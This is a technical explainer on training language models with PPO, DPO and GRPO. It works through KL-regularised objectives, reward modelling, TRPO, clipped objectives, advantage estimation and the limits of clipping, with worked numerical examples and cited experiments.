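# Proximal policy optimization and direct preference optimization: stability, drift and forgetting

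## The objective that both methods share

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. PPO was introduced in 2017 as a general algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. It later became the usual optimiser in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that helped turn text predictors into chat assistants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO and showed that a model could be trained towards the same goal with a classification loss, without reinforcement learning. That goal is to maximise the reward for good answers minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with.

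### Policies, reference models and preference pairs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in view of the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a function from situations to probability distributions over actions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes language models in these terms: the prompt is the situation, the complete answer is the action, and the episode ends there because the answer does not determine the next prompt. The model receives one reward for the whole answer. PPO nevertheless computes its updates token by token, so the token-level description matters too.

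After pre-training alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by raising the log-probability of good example answers. Developers then usually freeze a copy of the resulting model, called the reference model or π_ref. They continue training a second copy, and measure or penalise how far it moves from the reference.

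The next component is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one that somebody preferred. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about late work. The preferred answer drafts a polite apology, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Rafailov and colleagues note that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. One dataset they use contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a labelled pair.

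### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison yields no number, only a winner. The standard bridge from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to the economics and psychology of choice: if a judge perceives each score plus some random noise, and the noise terms are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, this is the probability that results.

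Developers commonly build a reward model by attaching a small linear layer to the SFT model, which turns its final internal state into one number, the score. They run both answers of a pair through this network and compute the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data because further passes risk overfitting.

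This loss depends only on differences between scores. If every answer to a given prompt gained five points, each predicted preference would stay the same, so the shift could not be detected from the data. This property is a limitation for someone who wants to know how good an answer is in absolute terms, but it is harmless for training a policy, and DPO depends on it.

The assumption of a single hidden score is a more serious problem. It implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Zeng and colleagues show that a group can violate this even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two thirds of the group then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No assignment of scores can reproduce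 these preferences. PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model and standard DPO both have this problem, so it is not a reason to choose one over the other.

### Measuring distance between models

The penalty in the shared objective needs a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = the average of log P(y) − log Q(y), over answers y drawn from P.

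The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence determines which one the samples come from. In Lambert's usage, reverse KL is computed on answers sampled from the policy in training. It grows when the policy puts weight on answers that are improbable under the other distribution, but answers that the policy has stopped giving barely affect it. Forward KL is computed on samples from the other distribution, either a dataset or the reference model, and it becomes very large when the policy has stopped giving answers that are still common there. SFT minimises a forward KL from the example answers to the policy, while the penalty in RLHF, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is a reverse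 KL. Zeng and colleagues call this same penalty "forward", so the order of the two symbols is a safer guide than the name.

In practice, researchers estimate the divergence from a sample of the policy's answers rather than summing over all possible answers. They score each answer's tokens with both models, add up the differences in log-probability along the answer, and average the totals over the sample. Because the differences add up, drift over long answers can reach several nats. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with divergence targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. At 3 nats, a typical answer from the trained policy is about twenty times as probable under that policy as under the reference.

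On-policy learning uses answers that the current model has just generated, while offline learning uses a dataset fixed in advance. SFT is offline. DPO in its original form is also offline, even when the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, because the dataset isn't updated as the model changes during training. PPO collects new answers from the current model at every iteration.

### The objective and its exact solution

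Rafailov and colleagues write the objective of RLHF as the search for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts from a dataset and answers from the policy. The coefficient β sets the price of departure: a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. They give two reasons for having a penalty at all. The reward model has seen only answers of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable far from them. Without a penalty the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety.

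The problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimise, the average under π of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first cannot fall below zero, which it reaches only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls it the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and renormalise.

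To see what β does, suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.00003 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| KL from reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

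At β = 1, answer A's weight is 0.5 × e, or about 1.36, and the other two keep 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.86, gives the fourth column. The expected reward is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, for a total of 0.62. A policy that always gave answer A would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.69, and its total of 0.31 would be lower than the untrained reference's 0.50. At β = 0.1 the penalty for that policy is only 0.07, and the best policy gives answer A nearly all the probability. Lowering β further changes almost nothing, because the divergence is already close to 0.69 nats (the logarithm of 2), its value when all the probability moves to an answer that started with half.

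B and C have equal rewards, and their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 2 at both settings. The exact solution always preserves the relative probabilities of answers with equal rewards, and it gives no probability to an answer that has none under the reference. Actual training does not guarantee either property. The example also shows how much the direction of the divergence can matter. At β = 1, the forward KL is 0.12 and the reverse KL is 0.11, but at β = 0.1 they are 4.3 and 0.69, because B and C make up half of the reference model's answers and almost none of the policy's.

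Adding five points to all three rewards would multiply every weight by the same factor, which renormalising removes. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that if two rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, so comparisons cannot determine the constant but the optimal policy can be found without it.

The formula describes the policy that training should reach, but it gives no practical way to sample from that policy, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible sequences of just ten tokens. The formula also assumes that β is positive. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models and for models that use software tools leave the penalty out, which is equivalent to setting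 β to zero.

### Stability, drift and forgetting

Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable" and DPO "stable", and others have repeated the comparison ever since, but "stable" can refer to at least three properties. The first is that no single update should damage the policy so badly that the next batch of answers is useless. The second is that a training run should not collapse after thousands of reasonable steps, or succeed with one random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training) and fail with another. The third is that the finished model's behaviour should have changed little except where the training was meant to change it.

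A training run can be stable even when the model drifts from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues' theoretical argument against PPO is about noisy gradients, the estimated directions in which to adjust the model's parameters. It therefore concerns the stability of training and doesn't establish how a DPO-trained model behaves on prompts unlike those in its dataset. Lambert shows a run of GRPO, a relative of PPO, on a model with seven billion parameters and β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the KL from the reference rises and then fluctuates, which he describes as a healthy shape.

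Drift is movement of the model's output distribution away from the reference model's, and the KL divergence measures it on a chosen set of prompts. Forgetting is the loss of an ability or reliable behaviour that the model had before the new training, and detecting it requires a test of that ability or behaviour. A model can drift a good deal without forgetting anything, for example by starting every reply with a new greeting. It can also lose an important behaviour, such as refusing one rare kind of dangerous request, while showing almost no drift on ordinary prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well drift predicts forgetting.

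### How far "the same optimum" goes

PPO and DPO share the optimum π* under conditions that real training meets only in part. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) confirms that they lead to the same policy when they use the same β and the reward model is the best fit to the same comparisons. But the derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, and a neural network is less flexible. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs small cases with restricted policies in which the two methods produce different results. In one, DPO returns the reference model unchanged, while RLHF moves away from the worst answer. In another, DPO produces the better policy.

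Two papers from 2026 add further conditions. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proves that the optimum of RLHF need not minimise the DPO loss when an assumption implicit in the derivation fails. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* points out that DPO's β is the weight on the KL penalty divided by the scale of the noise in the labellers' judgements, so the two are equal only when that scale is one. The same β in two configuration files may therefore correspond to different weights on the KL penalty.

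With those reservations, PPO approaches the optimum by sampling answers from the policy as it trains, scoring them with the reward model and updating the policy in many small steps. Its clipped objective removes the incentive for large steps. DPO rearranges the closed-form solution so that the policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference model serve as the reward, and fits them directly to a fixed set of preference pairs.

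## How PPO updates a model, and why it clips

PPO is a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a sample of a policy's behaviour to estimate how to change the policy's parameters to raise the expected reward. The basic method updates the parameters once per sample, but PPO updates them several times because collecting new samples takes a lot of time or computation. It clips its objective to keep the extra updates from making the policy much worse.

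### The policy gradient and reused data

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, describes text generation as a series of choices. The state is the prompt x together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy gradient for such a series is

g = average of A_t · ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the log-probability of token y_t fastest. A_t is the advantage: how much better the token did than the policy's average choice at that point. A step along g makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

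Other weights, including the answer's total reward, could replace A_t and the gradient would still be right on average. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prefer the advantage because it gives almost the lowest possible variance. Suppose every sampled answer to an easy prompt scores between 8 and 10. Weighting by the raw score pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the poor ones, and it takes many samples for the slightly stronger push on the best answers to stand out from the noise. Subtracting the expected score of about 9 gives the better answers positive weights and the worse ones negative weights.

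The average in the formula is over tokens sampled from the current policy. Each step changes the policy, so after one step the batch comes from an earlier version of it. Discarding the batch then is wasteful, because a language model has to write every answer token by token. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that taking several steps on the same batch is not well justified and often produces "destructively large policy updates".

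Each sampled token contributes A_t · log π to the objective that the gradient steps increase. If A_t is negative, this contribution grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero, so repeated steps keep pushing the probability down, even though the negative A_t may come from one unlucky sample.

Part of the remedy is to reweight the old data. PPO uses the probability ratio

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t),

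where π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and takes the average of ρ_t · A_t as its starting objective. If the old policy gave a token probability 0.1 and the new one gives it 0.2, the token counts double, because the new policy would choose it twice as often. Researchers call this average a surrogate objective, since it stands in for the expected reward of a policy that has not yet produced any answers.

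The surrogate is accurate only near the old policy. It corrects for the new policy's different token probabilities at each position, but the partial answers before that position and the advantage estimates still come from the old policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) shows that the surrogate and the true expected reward have the same value and the same gradient at the old policy. A sufficiently small step that improves one therefore improves the other, but this does not establish how small the step must be. The surrogate's maximum can be far from the old policy. For example, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.01 keeps increasing the surrogate until that probability reaches 1, a ratio of 100.

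### TRPO's hard limit

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is the method that PPO set out to simplify. It starts from a theorem about how much the surrogate can overstate an improvement. The expected reward of a new policy is at least

surrogate − C · (largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state),

with C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)². Here M is the size of the largest advantage and γ is the discount factor, a number by which the algorithm multiplies rewards once for every step of delay. If each update maximises this lower bound, the expected reward can never fall. Unfortunately C is enormous. At γ = 0.99, a common value in robotics, it is 39,600 times M, and the resulting steps are too small to be useful.

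TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate while keeping KL(π_old ‖ π), averaged over the sampled states, at or below a fixed δ, which was 0.01 in the original experiments. The theorem does not strictly cover this version, because the theorem uses the largest divergence rather than the average and assumes exact advantages. Schulman and colleagues still found that TRPO tended to improve steadily with little tuning.

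Enforcing a hard limit is more complicated than following a gradient. TRPO approximates the surrogate with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, whose coefficients form a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. That matrix is too large to store for a big network, so TRPO finds the step using conjugate gradients, which requires only products of the matrix with vectors. Ten products per update were enough in the original experiments. Each takes about as much computation as a gradient, so in a naive implementation they would account for over 90% of the work. Computing them on a tenth of the data reduces their total computation to about that of one gradient. Finally, TRPO tries the full step and shrinks it until the surrogate improves and the limit holds. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a large step that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

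The amount of computation was therefore manageable, and the 2017 objection to TRPO was mostly that it was complicated. Schulman and colleagues add that TRPO does not work with networks with random noise, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), or with a policy that shares parameters with the network that predicts rewards.

A penalty with a smaller, hand-picked weight would have been much simpler. In the TRPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared the hard limit with a fixed penalty, trying step sizes a factor of three apart and keeping the best. Over five runs per task, the fixed penalty did well on the two easier problems but never produced a policy that moved a simulated hopper or walker forward, while TRPO solved all four. The 2017 paper's explanation is that no single weight suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem, because the relation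 between reward and divergence changes as the policy learns.

TRPO's limit and the penalties in this comparison both apply to the distance from the old policy, which changes during training. Many permitted steps in the same direction can move a model far from its starting point, so neither replaces the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### The clipped objective

PPO keeps the aim of small updates but builds it into the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps suffice. The clipped objective is the average over all sampled tokens of

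min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ).

The clip function returns ρ_t unchanged when it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer bound. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.5 under the old policy stays within the bounds if its probability under the new policy is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Advantage | Ratio ρ | ρ · A | Clipped ratio · A | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
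| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None: the term is flat |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None: the term is flat |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the token's probability |

When a good token has already become 30% more probable, raising its probability further leaves the minimum at 1.2, so the token no longer affects the update. A bad token that has become 30% less probable also stops affecting the update. In the other two rows, a good token has become less probable or a bad one more probable. This can easily happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update meant for one token may move another's probability in the wrong direction. In these two cases the unclipped term is the smaller one, and its gradient works to reverse the change in probability.

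Taking the minimum makes this correction possible. An objective that used only the clipped term would be flat in all four rows, so a good token whose ratio had fallen to 0.7 would receive no gradient to raise its probability again. The minimum also ensures that the clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, which is why Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. But it is a bound only on the surrogate, which can itself misestimate the true reward.

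Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) write out the gradient in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*. A token contributes ρ_t · A_t · ∇ log π if its ratio ρ_t is within ε of 1 or has moved in the direction opposite to its advantage A_t. Otherwise it contributes nothing. At the start of each batch the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the plain policy gradient. Clipping can therefore take effect only from the second step on that batch.

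In one simulated hopper example, the clipped objective was highest at a policy about 0.02 nats from the old one, a distance of the same order as TRPO's limit. But clipping only removes the incentive to go further, and a ratio can still end up outside the range. For this reason, *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) notes that clipping does not define a formal trust region.

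### The 2017 ablation

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with other ways of limiting PPO's updates, keeping all other settings the same. The alternatives included fixed KL penalties and an adaptive penalty with a target divergence for each update. The adaptive penalty's weight doubles for the next update if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5.

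The tests covered seven simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping and reaching. Each task had three runs with different random seeds, and each run trained for a million timesteps. A run's score was its average total reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on that task scored 1. Each figure below is an average over all 21 runs.

| Limit on the update | Settings tried | Average scores, in the same order |
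|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | weight = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The clearest result is that reusing data without any limit works badly. These runs made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 timesteps in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps per batch if a single simulated robot collects the data. The average score was negative largely because of one task, a running robot called the half cheetah, on which the unlimited version did far worse than a random policy.

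The evidence that clipping beats a penalty is weaker. The best clipped version scores 0.08 higher than the best adaptive penalty and 0.10 higher than the best fixed one, but changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers its score by 0.12, to below both penalties. The table of scores does not include the spread between seeds. The adaptive penalty scores only 0.02 higher than the fixed one, so the case against fixed penalties rests more on the TRPO experiments with the hopper and walker than on this comparison. Hsu and colleagues later argued that researchers may have discarded KL penalties too soon because of such benchmarks.

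These networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, or a few thousand parameters. They learned from scratch to choose continuous joint movements. A language model has billions of parameters, chooses among many thousands of discrete tokens and is already competent when PPO starts. The ablation explains why clipping became the default, but it does not measure how well clipping works in RLHF.

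PPO's simplicity was another advantage. Clipping adds a few lines of code to a plain policy gradient, and PPO performed well against more complicated methods. It had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, but over the last 100 episodes a more complicated method called ACER did best in 28 games and PPO in 19.

### One PPO iteration on a language model

Tan and colleagues describe PPO as two nested loops. The outer loop collects new data with the current policy, and the inner loop takes gradient steps on those data. OpenAI applied this scheme to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. The PPO stage used about 31,000 prompts without human-written answers.

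At the start of each iteration, the policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the training program stores the answers with the probability that the policy gave to every token. These probabilities are the denominators of ρ for the rest of the iteration. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed replication of an earlier experiment on summarising text, used batches of 512 answers and a million answers in all, or about 1,950 iterations.

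The reward model then gives each finished answer one score, which the program assigns to the last token. Developers usually also subtract a small penalty at every token for departing from the reference model.

A single score at the end gives no indication of which tokens earned it. PPO spreads the credit with a value model V, a network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the total reward still to come. The change in this prediction after a token gives a first estimate of the token's advantage:

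δ_t = r_t + γ · V(after token t) − V(before token t),

where r_t is the reward assigned to token t itself. If a student's expected exam mark rises from 60 to 70 after one question, that question was worth ten marks more than expected, even though the final mark is still unknown.

The difficulty is that V may be wrong. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, mixes the immediate change with later ones:

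A_t = δ_t + (γλ) · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Developers commonly set γ to 1 for language models, so that a reward at the end of the answer is not discounted for earlier tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens and a final reward of 1, and the value model predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 before the first, second and third tokens.

| Token | Prediction before it | δ | Advantage at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.95 | at λ = 1 |
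|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0, the second token gets a negative advantage because the value model's prediction fell after it. This estimate is accurate and has little noise if the value model was right, but if it was wrong, the estimate is biased and more data will not fix it. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token. The second token's advantage is now positive because the final reward was higher than the predicted 0.7. At this setting, errors in the value model's predictions cause no bias, but each token's estimate includes the noise from everything that came after it.

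Over a long answer, even λ = 0.95 gives the value model a lot of influence. The surprise at the last of 200 tokens reaches the first token with a weight of 0.95¹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004, so the advantage estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the value model's intermediate predictions. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists 0.95, as in the 2017 robot experiments. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), which trained chat models on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers, used λ = 1.

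The value model's starting point matters too. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), like InstructGPT, started it as a copy of the reward model, which already scores text and only has to learn to score unfinished answers. In preliminary experiments for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for testing methods that learn from feedback, starting from the reward model produced much higher reward scores than starting from the SFT model. *AlpacaFarm* also found that rescaling advantages within each minibatch made training unstable, and switched to rescaling them over the whole batch.

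With the advantages fixed, the inner loop begins. For each minibatch, the program runs the current policy over the stored answers, divides each token's new probability by its stored one to get ρ, and takes a gradient step on the clipped objective. It also trains the value model to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the returns estimated from the rewards. The policy generates no new answers during these steps. After the last step, the updated model becomes the old policy, the program discards the batch, and the next iteration starts with fresh answers.

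Language-model training usually reuses each batch much less than the robot experiments did. The summarisation replication took four gradient steps per batch, while the robot runs took hundreds. But Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used one, two or four passes in different experiments and reported that more passes typically gave more stable results. Anthropic settled on ε = 0.2 after trying various settings. The summarisation replication and the 2026 chat-model experiments used the same value.

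PPO in this form keeps four models in memory:

- the policy, which training updates;
- the value model, which training also updates;
- the reward model, which is frozen;
- the reference model, which is frozen too.

The old policy does not need to be kept in memory as a fifth model, because its stored token probabilities are enough. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three models, leaving out the reward model. The two models being trained use the most memory for their size, because each also needs space for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The value model is often as large as the policy, but it can be smaller. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as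 a starting point for the value model.

### How GRPO replaces the value model

Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid the cost of the value model. They also doubted that such a model could learn accurate predictions for every token when only the last one gets a reward. GRPO estimates the expected reward by sampling several answers to the same prompt and averaging their scores. The advantage of answer i is

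A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. If four answers to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. In a group of two with different rewards, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, which makes the group resemble a preference pair.

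Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a trivial difference between answers can cause as large an update as a substantial one. Lian warns about this problem when rewards are nearly identical. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

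GRPO keeps the probability ratio, the clip and the minimum from PPO. It usually puts the penalty for diverging from the reference model in the loss rather than the reward. It also averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a long answer carries less weight than one in a short answer. Dropping the value model saves memory but increases sampling. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt than PPO, and DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 per question. In Lian's experiments with a number puzzle, sampling larger groups of answers made training more stable and the results more accurate.

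Giving every token the same advantage is crude when one step of a long solution is wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also includes a variant that scores each reasoning step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. With GRPO, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH set, and it beat its SFT version on every benchmark tested. Training without a value model can therefore work, although these results do not include a comparison with PPO. DeepSeek later used GRPO for its much larger general-purpose model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

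The *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update after each round of sampling. Every ratio was therefore 1 when the program computed the gradient, so the clipping in GRPO's formula had no effect.

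## Where clipping fails to keep PPO stable

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved too far, but the probability can still move further. The size of an update therefore depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the other tokens in the batch as well as on ε. Researchers measured this on simulated robots in 2019 and 2020. Two more problems have since appeared in language models. Clipping restricts rare tokens much more than common ones, and the software that samples answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

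### Why a flat objective is not a limit

Suppose a batch contains many good answers that use the same word in similar contexts. After a few gradient steps, the word's probability in one answer is 1.3 times its old value. This ratio is above the clipping limit of 1.2, so that occurrence no longer affects the gradient. Other occurrences may still be below the limit, and their gradients keep moving the shared parameters in the same direction. The first ratio then rises to 1.4 or 1.5, and clipping does not bring it back down. Momentum can also raise a ratio that is already past the limit, because optimisers such as Adam follow a running average of recent gradients. A token's earlier gradients therefore continue to move the parameters after its current gradient has become zero.

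Clipping also has no effect on the first step on each batch, as *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out. If the surrogate objective is steep or the learning rate is high, that step alone can move the policy well outside the clipping range.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019) showed in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that a clipped token's ratio will move further outside the clipping range, for a small enough step, if the gradient of the whole objective is at less than a right angle to the gradient of the token's own unclipped term. Across a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. With ε = 0.2, which sets an upper limit of 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on nearly every task. On three of the six robot tasks, more than 30% of the ratios ended up outside the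 range.

Keeping every sampled ratio inside the clipping range would still not limit the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the divergence from the old policy is 0.91 nats. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, the divergence can be arbitrarily large while the sampled ratio stays inside the clipping range.

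"Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" first proposes rollback, which reverses the slope of the objective outside the clipping range. For a token with an advantage of +1, the clipped objective stays at 1.2 when the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5. With a rollback strength of 0.3, the objective falls to 1.11 instead, so the gradient pushes the ratio back. The paper's full method, Truly PPO, applies a penalty based on the KL divergence instead of the ratio. On most tasks, it subtracted five times the divergence from the objective wherever the divergence reached 0.03 and the token's term had improved.

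Over ten random seeds, Truly PPO scored higher than PPO on five of six robot tasks. Its average reward was 15% higher on Hopper and 25% higher on Walker2d, but 6% lower on Swimmer. When Wang and colleagues loosened PPO's standard clipping by raising ε to 0.6, or removed it altogether, learning failed on all six tasks.

### How much of PPO's gain came from clipping

Engstrom and colleagues asked whether clipping was why PPO had outperformed TRPO, the older method with a hard limit on the KL divergence. The standard PPO code also contained nine details that the original PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, including rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training, initialising the networks in a particular way and clipping the value model's predictions. The TRPO code used for comparison had none of these details.

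Engstrom and colleagues trained both methods with and without these details, and also trained PPO without clipping. Each number below is the average reward across at least 80 trained policies.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
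| PPO with tuned details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the details to TRPO closed about half of its gap to PPO on Walker2d and 90% of the gap on Hopper. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details did much better than PPO. When neither method used the details, they performed almost equally well on Walker2d.

The version without clipping matched standard PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, within the margin of error, but was clearly worse on Walker2d. Tuning may explain why this version did so much better than the unclipped runs of Wang and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method and chose learning rates for the unclipped policy that were five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. A low learning rate also keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so it can probably partly replace clipping.

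In the same experiments, the largest probability ratios on Humanoid repeatedly exceeded PPO's clipping limit, even though the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed below 0.07, the limit TRPO used on that task.

Both papers tested PPO itself, but on small networks that learned to control simulated robots or, in part of Wang and colleagues' work, to play Atari games. Their figures are mainly of historical interest for language models, where some of the nine details, such as rescaling sensor readings, have no direct counterpart. Their practical advice has lasted better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as part of the algorithm and recommends tracking the approximate KL divergence during training, which can reveal a destructive update even when clipping is on.

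### Rare tokens and exploration

At any point in an answer, most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are very improbable. Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability. At ε = 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.001 once it reaches 0.0012, while a token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The second token can therefore go from 0.9 to 0.999 in one batch without reaching the limit, which reduces the combined probability of all other tokens from 0.1 to 0.001.

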